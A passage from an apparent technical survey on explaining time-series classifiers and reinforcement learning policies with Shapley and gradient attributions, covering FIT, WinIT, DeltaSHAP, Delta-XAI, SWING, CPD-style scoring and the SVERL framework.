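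An analyst can easily switch targets by accident. Kim and colleagues report that explanations of time series classifiers usually target whichever class is most probable at each step. Kim and colleagues instead choose one class for each pair of steps, by default the one whose probability rises most. In the example above, this would be action 2, whose attributions sum to −0.21 and then −0.19, matching the 0.02 rise in its probability. Over a whole episode, though, the class with the largest rise may differ between pairs, so a trace needs to explain the same action from start to finish.

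Beechey and colleagues explain the three states of a complete game of Mastermind, a code-breaking game, by showing how much each feature contributed to the probability of the optimal guess that the agent made in each state. Each explanation makes sense by itself, but a trace drawn through the three would mix different targets. If a policy is deterministic, the probability of the action it takes is always 1, and the base value is the share of steps in which it takes that action. The attributions then sum to 0.5 for an action that it takes half the time and to 0.95 for one that it takes 5% of the time. On a trace, the agent would appear to rely more on its inputs whenever it took a rare action.

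Explaining the gap between two actions does not always solve the problem. In *Counterfactual Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain the difference between the optimal action and a non-optimal one, which suits the question of why the agent chose one over the other. In the two-action example, the probability of action 1 minus that of action 2 has a base value of −0.40. The attributions sum to 0.42 and then 0.38 if the analyst keeps this order, but to 0.42 and then −0.38 if the analyst always subtracts the less preferred action's probability from the preferred one's. With the second method, the false jump is twice as large as before.

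Stobert, Lademann and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Strategy Optimization*, explained each output separately for an agent that runs the cooling system of a metal-processing plant. The agent receives 36 observations every two minutes and sets 13 actions, eleven of which turn a pump, chiller or cooling tower on or off. This produces 36 × 13 × 720 = 336,960 attributions per day, which the researchers aggregated instead of plotting over time.

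Their agent switched one of the chillers on in short bursts, which would make its attribution traces easy to misread. If the target is the on/off command, coded as 1 or 0, the sum of the attributions for that chiller must rise by 1 whenever it starts and fall by 1 whenever it stops. The traces would therefore spike often even if the policy compared a single temperature with a fixed threshold all day.

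### Why percentages break down

Converting attributions into percentages of their total to compare steps gives meaningless results when the total is close to zero. This total is the output minus the base value, and it can be close to zero even when the individual attributions are large, because positive and negative ones cancel.

Under the linear policy, a feature's share of the total can change drastically while its value and attribution stay constant. Suppose that $v$ moves smoothly from 1 to −1 while $\theta$ stays at 0.5. The attribution of $\theta$ is 0.1 throughout, which is 11% of the initial total of 0.9. When $v$ reaches −0.12, the total is 0.004 and the share of $\theta$ is 2,500%. At −0.125 the total is zero and the share is undefined. At −0.13 the share is −2,500%, and when $v$ reaches −1 it is −14%.

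Dividing by the sum of the absolute attributions removes the infinite values, but the result can still mislead. The share of $\theta$ now rises from 11% to 100% as $v$ passes through zero and then returns to 11%. The policy seems to have switched briefly to relying on $\theta$, when $v$ had only reached its average. This kind of share also hides the size of the deviation from the base value, so a feature can have a 90% share of either a large deviation or a negligible one.

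These events are common for a swimming robot, because an oscillating torque crosses its average at least twice per cycle. Using a single scale factor for the whole episode is safe, since it changes a trace's height but not its shape. Engelhardt and colleagues scale this way to compare the two rotors, dividing a feature's importance for each torque by that torque's standard deviation.

### Attribution against feature value

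The gate and the linear policy look alike over time, but plotting attribution against the feature's value instead of the step distinguishes them. If a feature does not interact with the others, its attribution depends only on its own value, as in the single-input sweeps, so all its points from an episode fall on one curve. For the linear policy, this curve is a straight line with a slope of 0.8, and the jump from 0.8 to −0.8 is a move from one end of the line to the other. For the gate, the attribution of $v$ is $v(0.5 + g)/2$, so the points lie on a line with a slope of 0.75 when the gate is open and 0.25 when it is closed. The two points from the example are both at $v = 1$, one on each line. Colouring the points by $g$ would show that the gate determines which line they fall on.

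Wang gives the example of a house-price model. Being near the bay may add a lot to the predicted price of one block of houses and much less to that of another block that is also near the bay but prone to flooding. He suggests investigating any case where a feature's contribution changes a lot while its value and the prediction hardly change. Requiring the prediction to stay nearly the same is stricter than necessary and would exclude the gate, whose output falls from 1 to 0. With a fixed target and background data, as in the sweeps, an attribution that changes while the feature's own value stays the same reveals an interaction, unless the change is due to sampling error.

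Bezold and colleagues plotted attribution against value for their controller with three compressors and a one-step forecast. The attributions of the forecast rise almost in a straight line, from negative when forecast demand is low to strongly positive when it is high. The plot for pressure is also nearly straight, which suggests that jumps in either input's attribution over time would mostly reflect jumps in the input itself. The points for the compressor loads scatter widely around a low hump that peaks at a load of about 0.4. The attributions of the fixed-speed machine tend to be negative when it is switched off, which Bezold and colleagues find counterintuitive and interpret with caution. The scatter could mean that the effect of a machine's load depends on the pressure or the demand, or it could be noise in the estimates. Repeating the calculation for the same states with different sampled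 coalitions would show how much of it is noise.

A thin curve is weaker evidence than a wide scatter, because features in an episode tend to vary together. If the gate were open whenever $v$ was positive and closed whenever it was negative, the points would form a single bent line, with a slope of 0.75 on the right and 0.25 on the left. A policy without a gate would produce the same line if it responded more strongly to positive values. Only states in which $v$ and $g$ break this pattern could distinguish the two policies, and the agent may never visit those states on its own.

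For the swimmer, Engelhardt and colleagues drew these plots for five of the eight observations while testing how the choice of background data affects SHAP. They did not mark the points from the time series on them, and the time series shows the torques and attributions but not the velocity. If the points from before and after step 10 lay on one narrow curve, that would support their explanation much more strongly than the jump in torque alone can.

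### Local sensitivity

None of these plots directly measures how the policy would respond to a slightly different input. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that users cannot in general infer this from attributions produced by complete and linear methods, including SHAP. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no rule based on these attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the model behaves near a given input, such as whether its output rises or falls with a feature. Two models can have identical attributions and behave in opposite ways near the input, or have different attributions and behave identically there.

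This is because SHAP compares the current input with background data that may be far from it. A positive attribution means roughly that the feature's present value gives a higher output than its typical values do, not that a further increase would raise the output. The theorem compares different models at one input, but the same limitation applies to a trace, which follows one model across different inputs.

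A torque might equal $2v$, limited to the range −1 to 1, where $v$ is positive as often as negative. At $v = 1$ the torque is at its limit, so its local sensitivity to $v$ is zero, yet the attribution of $v$ is 1, the largest possible. At $v = 0$ the attribution is zero and the local sensitivity is 2. As $v$ swings back and forth, the attribution trace is furthest from zero exactly when small changes in $v$ have no effect on the torque.

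The gate can even close without changing the traces. If $v$ is zero at that moment, the output and both attributions are zero before and after. But the output's sensitivity to $v$ drops from 1 to 0, so the next change in $v$ will have no effect. A flat trace therefore doesn't prove that the policy's use of a feature has stayed the same.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model many times when a question concerns its response to specific changes. For very small changes, the gradient is enough. For the swimmer, raising and lowering each of the eight observations slightly, just before and just after step 10, takes only 32 runs of the policy network and gives the sensitivities of both torques. If the slope for the sideways velocity were about the same before and after, the jump in its trace would come from the velocity, as Engelhardt and colleagues assume. If the slope changed sign,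 the policy would have started to respond to the velocity in the opposite way. If the slope fell to zero, the torque might have reached its limit, and larger changes would be needed to find out.

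## The view that the change between two steps should be explained directly

A jump in an attribution trace may only reflect a jump in the model's output, so an analyst can choose to explain the change in output directly. For example, the analyst asks why the swimmer's torque fell from 0.9 to −0.7, rather than why it is −0.7. This view comes mostly from research on patient monitoring, where a model updates a risk estimate as new vital signs and laboratory results arrive.

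In *Delta-XAI*, Kim and colleagues argue for explaining the change directly, using sepsis as an example. A predicted risk of 50% is an improvement for a patient whose last prediction was 90%, but a deterioration for one whose last prediction was 10%. In both cases, an ordinary attribution divides the gap between 50% and the same base value among the features. In another of their examples, the risk rises from 10% to 90% and then falls to 70%. The doctor wants to know what lowered it by 20 points, but an attribution of the 70% still mostly highlights whatever keeps the risk high. The figures in both examples are illustrative. Outside medicine, Wang proposed explanations for wind turbines that combine changes in the feature values, the predictions and the feature contributions.

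### Early methods for rising risk

An early version of the idea adapted Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that moves the input $x$ in a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to its actual value and accumulates the gradient on the way:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha (x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, so the method is complete. The baseline $x'$ is usually all zeros. *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a baseline that repeats each patient's last measurements from before the period in question, as if nothing had changed since. In the paper's example, a patient's temperature has risen from 98°F to 102°F. A slightly higher temperature now might hardly affect the predicted risk, but the path from 98°F to 102°F crosses the fever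 threshold of 100.4°F, where the risk may respond strongly.

An intensive-care doctor and two medical students judged more than 800 laboratory results that this method and several others picked for 40 alerts. They accepted 57% of this method's choices as signs that the patient had got worse, compared with 52% for the best methods based on simple statistics and 24% for random recent results. The intervals around 57% and 52% overlap widely. The raters judged whether the choices were medically plausible, not whether they were faithful to a model, and the alerts came from a different model than the explanations.

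Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, asked how much of a shift in the prediction a new observation accounts for. Their score, FIT (Feature Importance in Time), uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one probability distribution approximates another and is zero only when the two are equal. Let $p_t$ be the current prediction, $p_{t-1}$ the previous one, and $p_{t-1,S}$ the prediction from the past plus the new values of the features in $S$ alone. Then

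$$I(S,t) = \mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1}) - \mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1,S}) .$$

The first term is the total shift, and the second is the part of that shift that remains unexplained once the features in $S$ are known. To compute the second term, Tonekaboni and colleagues train a separate model to generate plausible values for the other features.

FIT was good at finding the moment of a change. In one simulated dataset, the label depends on one feature in one hidden state and on a different feature in another. Gradient-based methods found the right feature but marked it as important for as long as the state lasted, while FIT identified the moment of the switch.

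But a FIT score does not show whether a feature raised or lowered the risk. A feature that accounts for an entire rise in risk from 10% to 50% scores $\mathrm{KL}(0.5\,\|\,0.1) = 0.51$. A feature that accounts for an entire fall from 90% to 50% also scores 0.51, because swapping the two outcomes does not change the divergence. FIT therefore cannot distinguish the two patients in the sepsis example. Scores can be negative, but a negative score only means that the prediction would be worse with the feature's new value alone than with no new information. If the risk rises from 10% to 50%, but the new value of one feature alone would have lowered it to 2%, that feature scores −0.76. If the risk falls from 90% to 50%, but the feature alone would have raised it to 98%, the score is also −0.76.

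FIT also misses delayed effects, because it assigns importance only to the newest observations. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, using simulated data in which a spike in one feature changes the label two steps later. FIT's average precision at finding the spike was 0.002 out of 1, compared with 0.803 when the label changed immediately. Their method, WinIT (Windowed Feature Importance in Time), scored 0.996 on the delayed version.

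WinIT removes a feature over a stretch of time. Let $i_a^b$ be the size of the change in the prediction at step $b$ when the feature is unknown from step $a$ to step $b$. The importance of the observation at step $a$ is then

$$I(a,b) = i_a^b - i_{a+1}^b .$$

If the spike is at step $a$, removing the feature from $a$ onwards changes the later prediction, but removing it from $a+1$ onwards does not, so the difference isolates the effect of the spike. WinIT then averages $I(a,b)$ over the next several predictions. Like FIT, it does not show the direction of a change, because $i$ measures only its size. It also compares two ways of hiding a feature from the same prediction, rather than comparing that prediction with an earlier one, so it can show that an old observation still matters but not why the risk has risen.

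### DeltaSHAP: the newest observations as players

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaSHAP*, restored the sign by returning to Shapley values. The players are only the observations that arrived at the latest step, and the target is the prediction with them minus the prediction without them:

$$\Delta = f(\text{past},\ \text{newest}) - f(\text{past}) .$$

For a subset $S$ of the new observations, DeltaSHAP's characteristic function is $v(S) = f(\text{past}, S) - f(\text{past})$. The method replaces a missing value with the last one recorded (forward filling). It draws 25 random orders of the new observations, adds the observations one at a time in each order, and averages each observation's effect on the prediction. A positive attribution means the new reading raised the predicted risk. A feature with no new reading receives no attribution.

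The last step of the procedure rescales the attributions so that they sum to $\Delta$. This is unnecessary because the effects already sum to $\Delta$ in any single order, and so do their averages across orders.

The target differs slightly from the change a doctor sees on the monitor. The previous risk estimate used data that ended an hour ago, whereas $f(\text{past})$ estimates the risk for the present hour with old values repeated. If the risk is rising because of a delayed effect of something measured yesterday, both terms of $\Delta$ include that effect, so it cancels out. Kim and colleagues list delayed effects among DeltaSHAP's limitations.

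DeltaSHAP reportedly improved explanation quality by 62% and reduced running time by 33% on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. The task was to predict a patient's decompensation (in practice, death) within 24 hours. The quality score, AUPD, measures how much the prediction changes as the top-ranked inputs are removed. DeltaSHAP scored 22.59, compared with 13.95 for the next best method. On a second dataset, for sepsis, the gain was about 13%.

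Shapley averaging seems to have contributed little to DeltaSHAP's advantage. With one random order instead of 25, DeltaSHAP still scored 22.14. When removed inputs were replaced with zeros instead of forward filled, it scored 8.49, below most of its competitors. The test removes inputs by forward filling, so much of the advantage may come from the method and the test using the same replacement. The time saving is also doubtful. It is based on rounded times of 0.02 and 0.03 seconds, and another table in the paper gives DeltaSHAP's time as 0.05 seconds.

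DeltaSHAP is simpler for a policy without memory. The only past is the previous observation, and forward filling replaces any missing values with the values from that observation. So $\Delta$ is exactly the change in the action since the last step, and the attributions are Shapley values with the previous observation as the only background data.

### Delta-XAI: explaining a difference of two predictions

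*Delta-XAI*, which Kim and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, generalises the idea to almost any attribution method. It considers models that read a window of the last $W$ observations, and defines a new function that returns the change in the prediction between two steps $T_1$ and $T_2$:

$$g = f(\text{window ending at } T_2) - f(\text{window ending at } T_1) .$$

This wrapper takes as input all the data that the two windows cover. Any method that can explain $f$ can then explain $g$, and Kim and colleagues adapt 14 methods this way, four of them with small changes.

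The wrapper is unnecessary for SHAP, Integrated Gradients and other linear, complete methods if both predictions use the same baseline. Explaining $g$ then gives the same result as subtracting the attributions of the two predictions. For a SHAP trace with fixed background data, the wrapper's attribution for each feature is the vertical distance between two points already on the trace.

The baseline condition matters in practice. GradientSHAP, a gradient-based SHAP method, was not complete when Kim and colleagues applied it directly to $g$, because the two windows had different baselines. They had to run it on each window with a shared baseline and subtract the results.

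Subtraction fails for other methods. Dynamask learns a mask that gives each input a value close to 1 if it matters for a prediction and close to 0 if it doesn't. An input with a mask value of 1 at both steps gets a difference of zero, even if its effect on the prediction has doubled. Kim and colleagues found that subtracting Dynamask's masks scored 0.14 on CPD, a measure of faithfulness defined below, while having Dynamask learn a single mask for $g$ scored 11.72.

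Written out in full, Kim and colleagues' version of the identity from the previous section sorts the change by the age of the inputs. Write $\phi_t(T)$ for the total attribution of everything observed at step $t$ when the prediction at step $T$ is explained. Then

$$f_{T_2} - f_{T_1} = \underbrace{\sum_{t > T_1} \phi_t(T_2)}_{\text{new}} + \underbrace{\sum_{t=T_2-W+1}^{T_1} \bigl[\phi_t(T_2) - \phi_t(T_1)\bigr]}_{\text{delayed}} - \underbrace{\sum_{t \le T_2-W} \phi_t(T_1)}_{\text{removed}} .$$

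The last sum starts at the oldest observation in the earlier window. For example, a model might read three values of one feature and weight them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 from oldest to newest, with a baseline of zero. The feature takes the values 1, 1, 2 and 4 over four steps. The prediction is 0.2 + 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.5 at step 3 and 0.2 + 0.6 + 2.0 = 2.8 at step 4, a rise of 1.3. The new value contributes 2.0. The values at steps 2 and 3, which are in both windows, together contribute 1.3 at step 3 and 0.8 at step 4, a delayed effect of −0.5. Dropping the value at step 1 subtracts the 0.2 it contributed. The total is 2.0 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3.

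In this example, the delayed part arises only because the observation has become older and the model gives older observations less weight. It can look like a change in how the model uses the feature, since the same observation now has a different attribution.

Kim and colleagues require the two windows to overlap. This formally excludes a policy that reads one observation at a time, although the identity still holds for such a policy.

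### SWING: integrating through recorded windows

Kim and colleagues object to ordinary Integrated Gradients because the straight line from zero passes through inputs that no patient would produce and ignores the order of events. Their alternative, SWING (Shifted Window Integrated Gradients), moves through data that the model has actually received. To explain the change from $T_1$ to $T_2$, it works as follows:

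1. Take two starting points, the window that ends one step before $T_1$ and the window that ends one step before $T_2$.
2. From each starting point, draw a path to the window at $T_1$ and another to the window at $T_2$. Each path passes through every recorded window in between, with straight lines only between neighbours.
3. Accumulate the gradients along all four paths, as in Integrated Gradients.
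4. For each starting point, subtract the attributions of the window at $T_1$ from those of the window at $T_2$, and average the two results.

The attributions sum to the change in the prediction, and they change sign if the two steps swap places.

If we add up a feature's attributions over time, most of this procedure cancels. The path from an old window to the one at $T_2$ first passes through the window at $T_1$, so subtracting the path to $T_1$ leaves only the stretch from $T_1$ to $T_2$. Subtracting leaves the same stretch with the other starting point. Each feature's total is therefore its Integrated Gradients attribution along the recorded path from the earlier window to the later one. For a policy without memory and two neighbouring steps, that path is a straight line from one observation to the next.

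When applied to such a policy, DeltaSHAP, which uses Shapley values, and SWING, which uses gradients, both compare the present with the agent's own recent past. An ordinary SHAP trace instead compares each step with the background data.

### Two baselines, two answers

This choice can reverse the sign of an attribution. In the gate example from the previous section, the torque is $a = vg$, where $v$ averages 0 and $g$ averages 0.5. Suppose $v$ rises from 1 to 2 while the gate closes, so the state $(v, g)$ goes from (1, 1) to (2, 0) and the torque falls from 1 to 0.

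With fixed background data, the attribution of $v$ is $v(0.5+g)/2$ and that of $g$ is $v(g-0.5)/2$. The change in each attribution is its value at the second state minus its value at the first.

The earlier state is the baseline, and the features change to their new values one at a time. If $v$ changes first, the torque rises from 1 to 2, and closing the gate then lowers it to 0. If the gate closes first, the torque falls from 1 to 0, and the rise in $v$ has no effect. The average effect over the two orders is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 for $v$ and (−2 − 1)/2 = −1.5 for $g$. Integrated Gradients along the straight line between the two states gives the same numbers.

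| | $v$ | $g$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution at (1, 1), fixed background | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Attribution at (2, 0), fixed background | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Change between the two | −0.25 | −0.75 | −1 |
| Attribution of the change, earlier state as baseline | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

Both methods account for the whole fall of 1, but the subtraction gives $v$ a negative share and the earlier-state baseline gives it a positive one. Both results are valid because the methods measure different things. The subtraction measures how each feature's contribution, relative to typical conditions, has changed. The contribution of $v$ fell from 0.75 to 0.5 because the closing gate reduced it by more than the rise in $v$ increased it. The earlier-state baseline measures how much of the fall came from the change in each feature. The rise in $v$ could only have raised the torque or left it unchanged, so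 its share is positive.

The second answer is more natural for someone who asks why the torque fell. Saying that $v$ accounted for a quarter of the fall would suggest that the torque would have fallen less if $v$ had stayed at 1, but it would still have fallen to 0. The doctor is asking the same kind of question. In one of Hardt and colleagues' cases, a statistical method gave an oxygen level of 100% as a reason for a patient's rising risk, although the level had already been 100%. Their own method identified a fall in diastolic blood pressure from 72 to 55.

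The mistake with the oxygen level can't occur with an earlier-state baseline, because replacing an unchanged feature with its earlier value alters nothing, so the feature always receives zero. But this also hides when the policy has stopped using an unchanged feature, which an analyst may want to find in a trace. When the gate closed with $v$ at 1 in the previous section, the fixed-background attribution of $v$ dropped from 0.75 to 0.25. With the earlier state as the baseline, $v$ gets 0 and the gate gets the entire fall of 1. This correctly explains what caused the fall but doesn't show that the policy now ignores $v$.

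The two calculations are more useful together because any disagreement between them, beyond sampling error, reveals an interaction between features. Without interactions, both would give the same answer. The extra calculation takes little compute for the swimmer. With a single earlier observation as the baseline, running the policy on 256 combinations of old and new values gives exact Shapley values for both torques. If the two answers agreed for the drop around step 10, that would fit Engelhardt and colleagues' explanation that the policy's use of the velocity had not changed, though it would not prove it.

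However, an analyst can't get a reliable trace by adding up the explanations of successive changes. Suppose the gate policy goes through a cycle: $v$ rises from 1 to 2 with the gate open, the gate closes, $v$ falls back to 1, and the gate opens again. The torque goes from 1 to 2, drops to 0, stays at 0 and returns to 1. With the previous state as the baseline at each step, $v$ receives 1, 0, 0 and 0, and $g$ receives 0, −2, 0 and 1. The state is back where it started, but the running totals are 1 for $v$ and −1 for $g$. After ten cycles they would be 10 and −10. Fixed-background attributions depend only on the current state, so they return to their starting values after every cycle. A swimming or running robot repeats similar movements throughout an episode, so an analyst who added up the changes could wrongly conclude that a feature was growing steadily more important.

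### How the methods score

To compare explanations of real models, researchers usually remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measure the effect. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, pointed out a flaw in removing them all at once. If one input raises the prediction by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, removing both leaves the prediction unchanged, and an explanation that correctly ranked them first looks worthless. They proposed removing the inputs one at a time and adding up the absolute changes. The result is the Cumulative Prediction Difference,

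$$\mathrm{CPD} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \bigl\lVert f(X_k^{\uparrow}) - f(X_{k+1}^{\uparrow}) \bigr\rVert_1 ,$$

where $X_k^{\uparrow}$ is the input without its $k$ highest-ranked values. In the example, CPD is 0.6 if the effects are independent. Cumulative Prediction Preservation (CPP) is the same sum for the lowest-ranked values, which should have little effect, so a lower score is better.

CPD does not depend on the order of the inputs within the top $K$. If two removals change the prediction by 0.3 and 0.1, CPD is 0.4 whichever comes first. AUPD, the Area Under Prediction Difference, averages CPD over all cut-offs up to $K$, so it is higher when the larger effect comes first. In the version that Kim and colleagues use for *Delta-XAI*, AUPD is 0.25 for this example in that order and 0.15 in the reverse order.

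Their main comparison applies these scores to $g$ for a recurrent network that predicts decompensation from 48 hours of MIMIC-III data. The two steps are one hour apart, and $K$ is 50. They replace removed values by forward filling, which produced fewer unrealistic inputs than zeros or averages did. All three scores are in thousandths.

| Method | CPD (higher is better) | AUPD (higher is better) | CPP (lower is better) |
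|---|---|---|---|
| SWING | 23.87 | 16.23 | 17.76 |
| WinIT | 19.64 | 12.25 | 29.22 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.42 | 9.10 | 33.55 |
| FIT | 3.40 | 2.70 | 35.52 |

SWING leads on all three, and it also had the best CPP in nearly all of the paper's other tests. Its lead on CPD is less consistent. When the prediction changed by at least 0.1 within the hour, which is when a doctor would most want an explanation, SWING's CPD was 1.4 times that of Integrated Gradients, compared with 1.8 times over all cases. With six hours between the two steps, WinIT was slightly ahead of SWING. With 24 hours, ordinary Integrated Gradients was ahead, scoring 45.75 to SWING's 41.07.

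The same group of researchers designed the methods and most of the scores. Kim and Yang worked on *TIMING*, which introduced CPD and CPP, on *DeltaSHAP*, which introduced AUPD, and on *Delta-XAI*. A wider set of tests on MIMIC-III gives reason for caution about the results, though the shared authorship doesn't make them wrong. The next table shows one headline score from each of five papers. Higher scores are better in every row, but scores are comparable only within a row.

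| Test | New method | Integrated Gradients | FIT | WinIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonekaboni and colleagues: loss of accuracy | FIT: 0.133 | 0.056 | 0.133 | – |
| Leung and colleagues: loss of accuracy | WinIT: 0.099 | 0.020 | 0.073 | 0.099 |
| Jang and colleagues: CPD with zeros | TIMING: 0.366 | 0.342 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| Kim and colleagues, *DeltaSHAP*: AUPD | DeltaSHAP: 22.59 | 13.46 | 12.60 | 10.06 |
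| Kim and colleagues, *Delta-XAI*: CPD | SWING: 23.87 | 13.42 | 3.40 | 19.64 |

Each new method ranked first in its own paper. The order of the older methods changes from test to test, even between the last two rows, which use the same database, task and type of network. WinIT is behind Integrated Gradients in one and well ahead of it in the other. The tests differ in which inputs they remove, how many they remove, and what they replace them with. Leung and colleagues had already found that how gradient-based methods rank against removal-based ones depends on how many later readings of a feature the test hides along with the important one. DeltaSHAP is not among the 14 methods in the *Delta-XAI* comparison, so it has not been compared directly with SWING.

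Forward filling also gives SWING an advantage. The test removes a reading by replacing it with the previous one. SWING's path consists of windows one step apart, so each reading moves from its previous value to its current one, and the attributions estimate the effect of nearly the same replacement. Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline estimates the effect of setting the reading to zero, which the test never does. The previous value is arguably the right comparison for a question about change, but then the test measures how well a method answers that question. A low score for Integrated Gradients therefore doesn't show that it explains single predictions badly.

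A more basic problem is that these scores ignore the sign of an attribution. CPD, CPP and AUPD rank inputs by absolute size so that methods with and without signs can be compared. For the gate, the fixed-background changes were −0.25 for $v$ and −0.75 for $g$, and the earlier-state attributions were 0.5 and −1.5. Both methods rank $g$ first and make it three times as large as $v$, so none of the three scores could distinguish them, even though they disagreed about the sign of $v$. Direction was also the main thing that FIT and WinIT lacked. The only evidence on direction comes from a few case studies. In these, for example, SWING linked a fall in blood pressure to a higher risk and a rise in blood oxygen to a lower one. These signs agree with medical knowledge, but they may still misrepresent how the model uses the inputs.

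All of these tests used classifiers on data from hospital patients, people's everyday movements and simulated signals, and the classifiers' outputs did not affect the data. A control policy's output changes what it observes next, and a torque can swing across its whole range several times in a few seconds, while most hourly risk estimates barely change. SWING's relative lead over Integrated Gradients on CPD was smaller for large changes, so its results on patients are weak evidence of how well it would explain a sudden reversal of the swimmer's rotor.

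## The view that the return should be explained as well as the action

The attributions discussed so far explain a model's output, such as a torque or a risk. But a reinforcement learning agent is trained to maximise its return, and a feature can determine what the agent does without affecting that return. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) argued in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* that researchers had overlooked the return and needed a separate way to explain it. In 2025, Beechey and colleagues extended the argument to three targets: behaviour (what the agent does), outcomes (the return it can expect) and predictions (an estimate of that return). They call the framework SVERL, for Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning.

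### Three characteristic functions

All three targets use the ordinary Shapley formula and differ only in the characteristic function. Let $s$ be the state to explain and $s_C$ the values of the features in the subset $C$. Among all the moments when those features have those values, $p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)$ is the proportion that the agent spends in state $s'$. For behaviour, the characteristic function is the average probability of action $a$ over those moments:

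$$\tilde\pi_s^a(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(s',a) .$$

Beechey and colleagues prove that no other policy restricted to the features in $C$ comes closer to the original, measured by mean squared error in the action's probability. For a continuous action such as a torque, the average action replaces the average probability.

For outcomes, the characteristic function is the return that the agent would get from $s$ if it had to act on partial information there:

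$$\tilde v_s^\pi(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\bigl[G_t \mid S_t = s\bigr], \qquad \mu(s_t,a) = \begin{cases} \tilde\pi_s^a(C) & \text{if } s_t = s,\\ \pi(s_t,a) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The agent sees only the features in $C$ whenever it is in state $s$, and sees everything elsewhere. For predictions, let $\hat v^\pi(s')$ be an estimate of the return from $s'$, made by the agent or by an observer. The characteristic function averages it in the same way as for behaviour:

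$$\hat v_s^\pi(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\hat v^\pi(s') .$$

An analyst can compute the behaviour and prediction functions by averaging numbers that the networks already produce, but to compute the outcome function, the analyst has to find out what happens when the agent acts differently.

### Why a value function does not explain the return

Several researchers had applied SHAP to value functions, for example in the control of power grids and traffic signals. Readers can easily mistake the results for each feature's effect on the return. Beechey and colleagues illustrate this mistake with a small grid that has two rows and two columns of ordinary squares, with a goal above each column. The agent starts in a random square in the lower row. Each move reduces the return by 1, and reaching a goal adds 10. Going north is best everywhere, and the return is 8 from the lower row and 9 from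 the upper row.

Suppose the agent is in the lower row. It spends equal time in all four squares, so the predicted return with neither coordinate known is 8.5. Learning the vertical coordinate, $y$, lowers the prediction to 8, whether or not the horizontal coordinate is already known. The attribution of $y$ is therefore −0.5. But if the agent could not see $y$, it would still go north and collect 8, so the effect of $y$ on the return is zero.

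The −0.5 comes from comparing the return in the lower row with the returns in the other places where the agent might be. These are all returns of an agent that sees all its features, so hiding $y$ from the value function changes what an observer would predict but not what the agent sees.

The opposite error, overlooking a feature that affects the return, is also possible. Beechey and colleagues consider an agent playing noughts and crosses perfectly against a perfect opponent. Every game ends in a draw, so the predicted return is always zero and every square has a prediction attribution of zero. But when the opponent has two marks in a line, an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block and lose, so those two marks have the highest outcome attributions.

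Beechey and colleagues say that earlier researchers often conflated the targets or left unclear which one they were explaining. This criticism is fair for anyone who applied SHAP to a value function and drew conclusions about behaviour. It also applies to the later SafeRL-Lite experiment, which explained Q-values. It is less fair for Liessner and colleagues' driving study, which computed attributions for the car's acceleration and interpreted them as reasons for that acceleration. Their action was continuous, so averaging it made sense. SVERL uses probabilities because averaging can fail when discrete actions are coded as numbers. If 0 is left, 1 is brake and 2 is right, the average of left and right is "brake".

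### A road sign that affects the turn but not the return

The driverless car from the first section shows how a feature can affect the action but not the return. At the junction described there, both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes. The car then comes to a second junction, where the sign points left and gives a distance of 2 miles. A wrong turn here takes the car off the map and ends the episode. Each turn gives a reward of −1, and reaching the destination gives a reward of 10.

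Either the direction or the distance alone is enough to identify the junction, so the two features have equal attributions. The table gives the value for each.

| Target | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of the turn taken | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome: return | 0 | 2.5 |
| Prediction: estimated return | −0.25 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign determines which way the car turns, but the return is 8 either way. At the second, a car that couldn't see the sign would turn the wrong way half the time, so its expected return would be (9 − 1)/2 = 4 instead of 9. Seeing the sign therefore raises the expected return by 5. The predictions differ from both. They are negative at the first junction because the destination is far away, and positive at the second because it is near.

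The outcome row also behaves unlike any attribution trace in the earlier sections. The return rises by 1 between the junctions, from 8 to 9, but the attributions rise by 5 in total because the base value, the return of a car that sees nothing at the current junction, falls from 8 to 4. Behaviour and prediction attributions have a fixed base value as long as the explained action stays the same, whereas outcome attributions have a different one in every state. A jump in an outcome trace may therefore mean that mistakes would now lower the return more, even if the actual return has hardly changed.

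The fixed base value also means that each feature's behaviour attributions for a given action average exactly zero over the agent's experience, as Beechey and colleagues prove. The same is true of its prediction attributions. This is because averaging $\tilde\pi_s^a(C)$ over all states gives the action's overall probability, whatever $C$ is, so revealing one more feature never changes the average. For the right turn, each feature of the sign has 0.25 at the first junction and −0.25 at the second. The average of such a trace therefore contains no information about the feature's importance, and analysts have to average absolute values instead. Outcome attributions need not average zero. Here they average 1.25, although Beechey and colleagues leave open how useful that average is.

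### Three states of a Mastermind game

A game of Mastermind shows how the three targets diverge over a whole episode. In Beechey and colleagues' version, the agent has three attempts to guess a two-letter code made of As and Bs. After each guess it receives a position clue (the number of correct letters in the correct place) and a misplaced clue (the number of correct letters in the wrong place). The reward is −1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a correct one. The features are the letters and clues on the board, and unused rows are empty. In this episode, the hidden code is AB, and the agent guesses AA, then BA, then AB.

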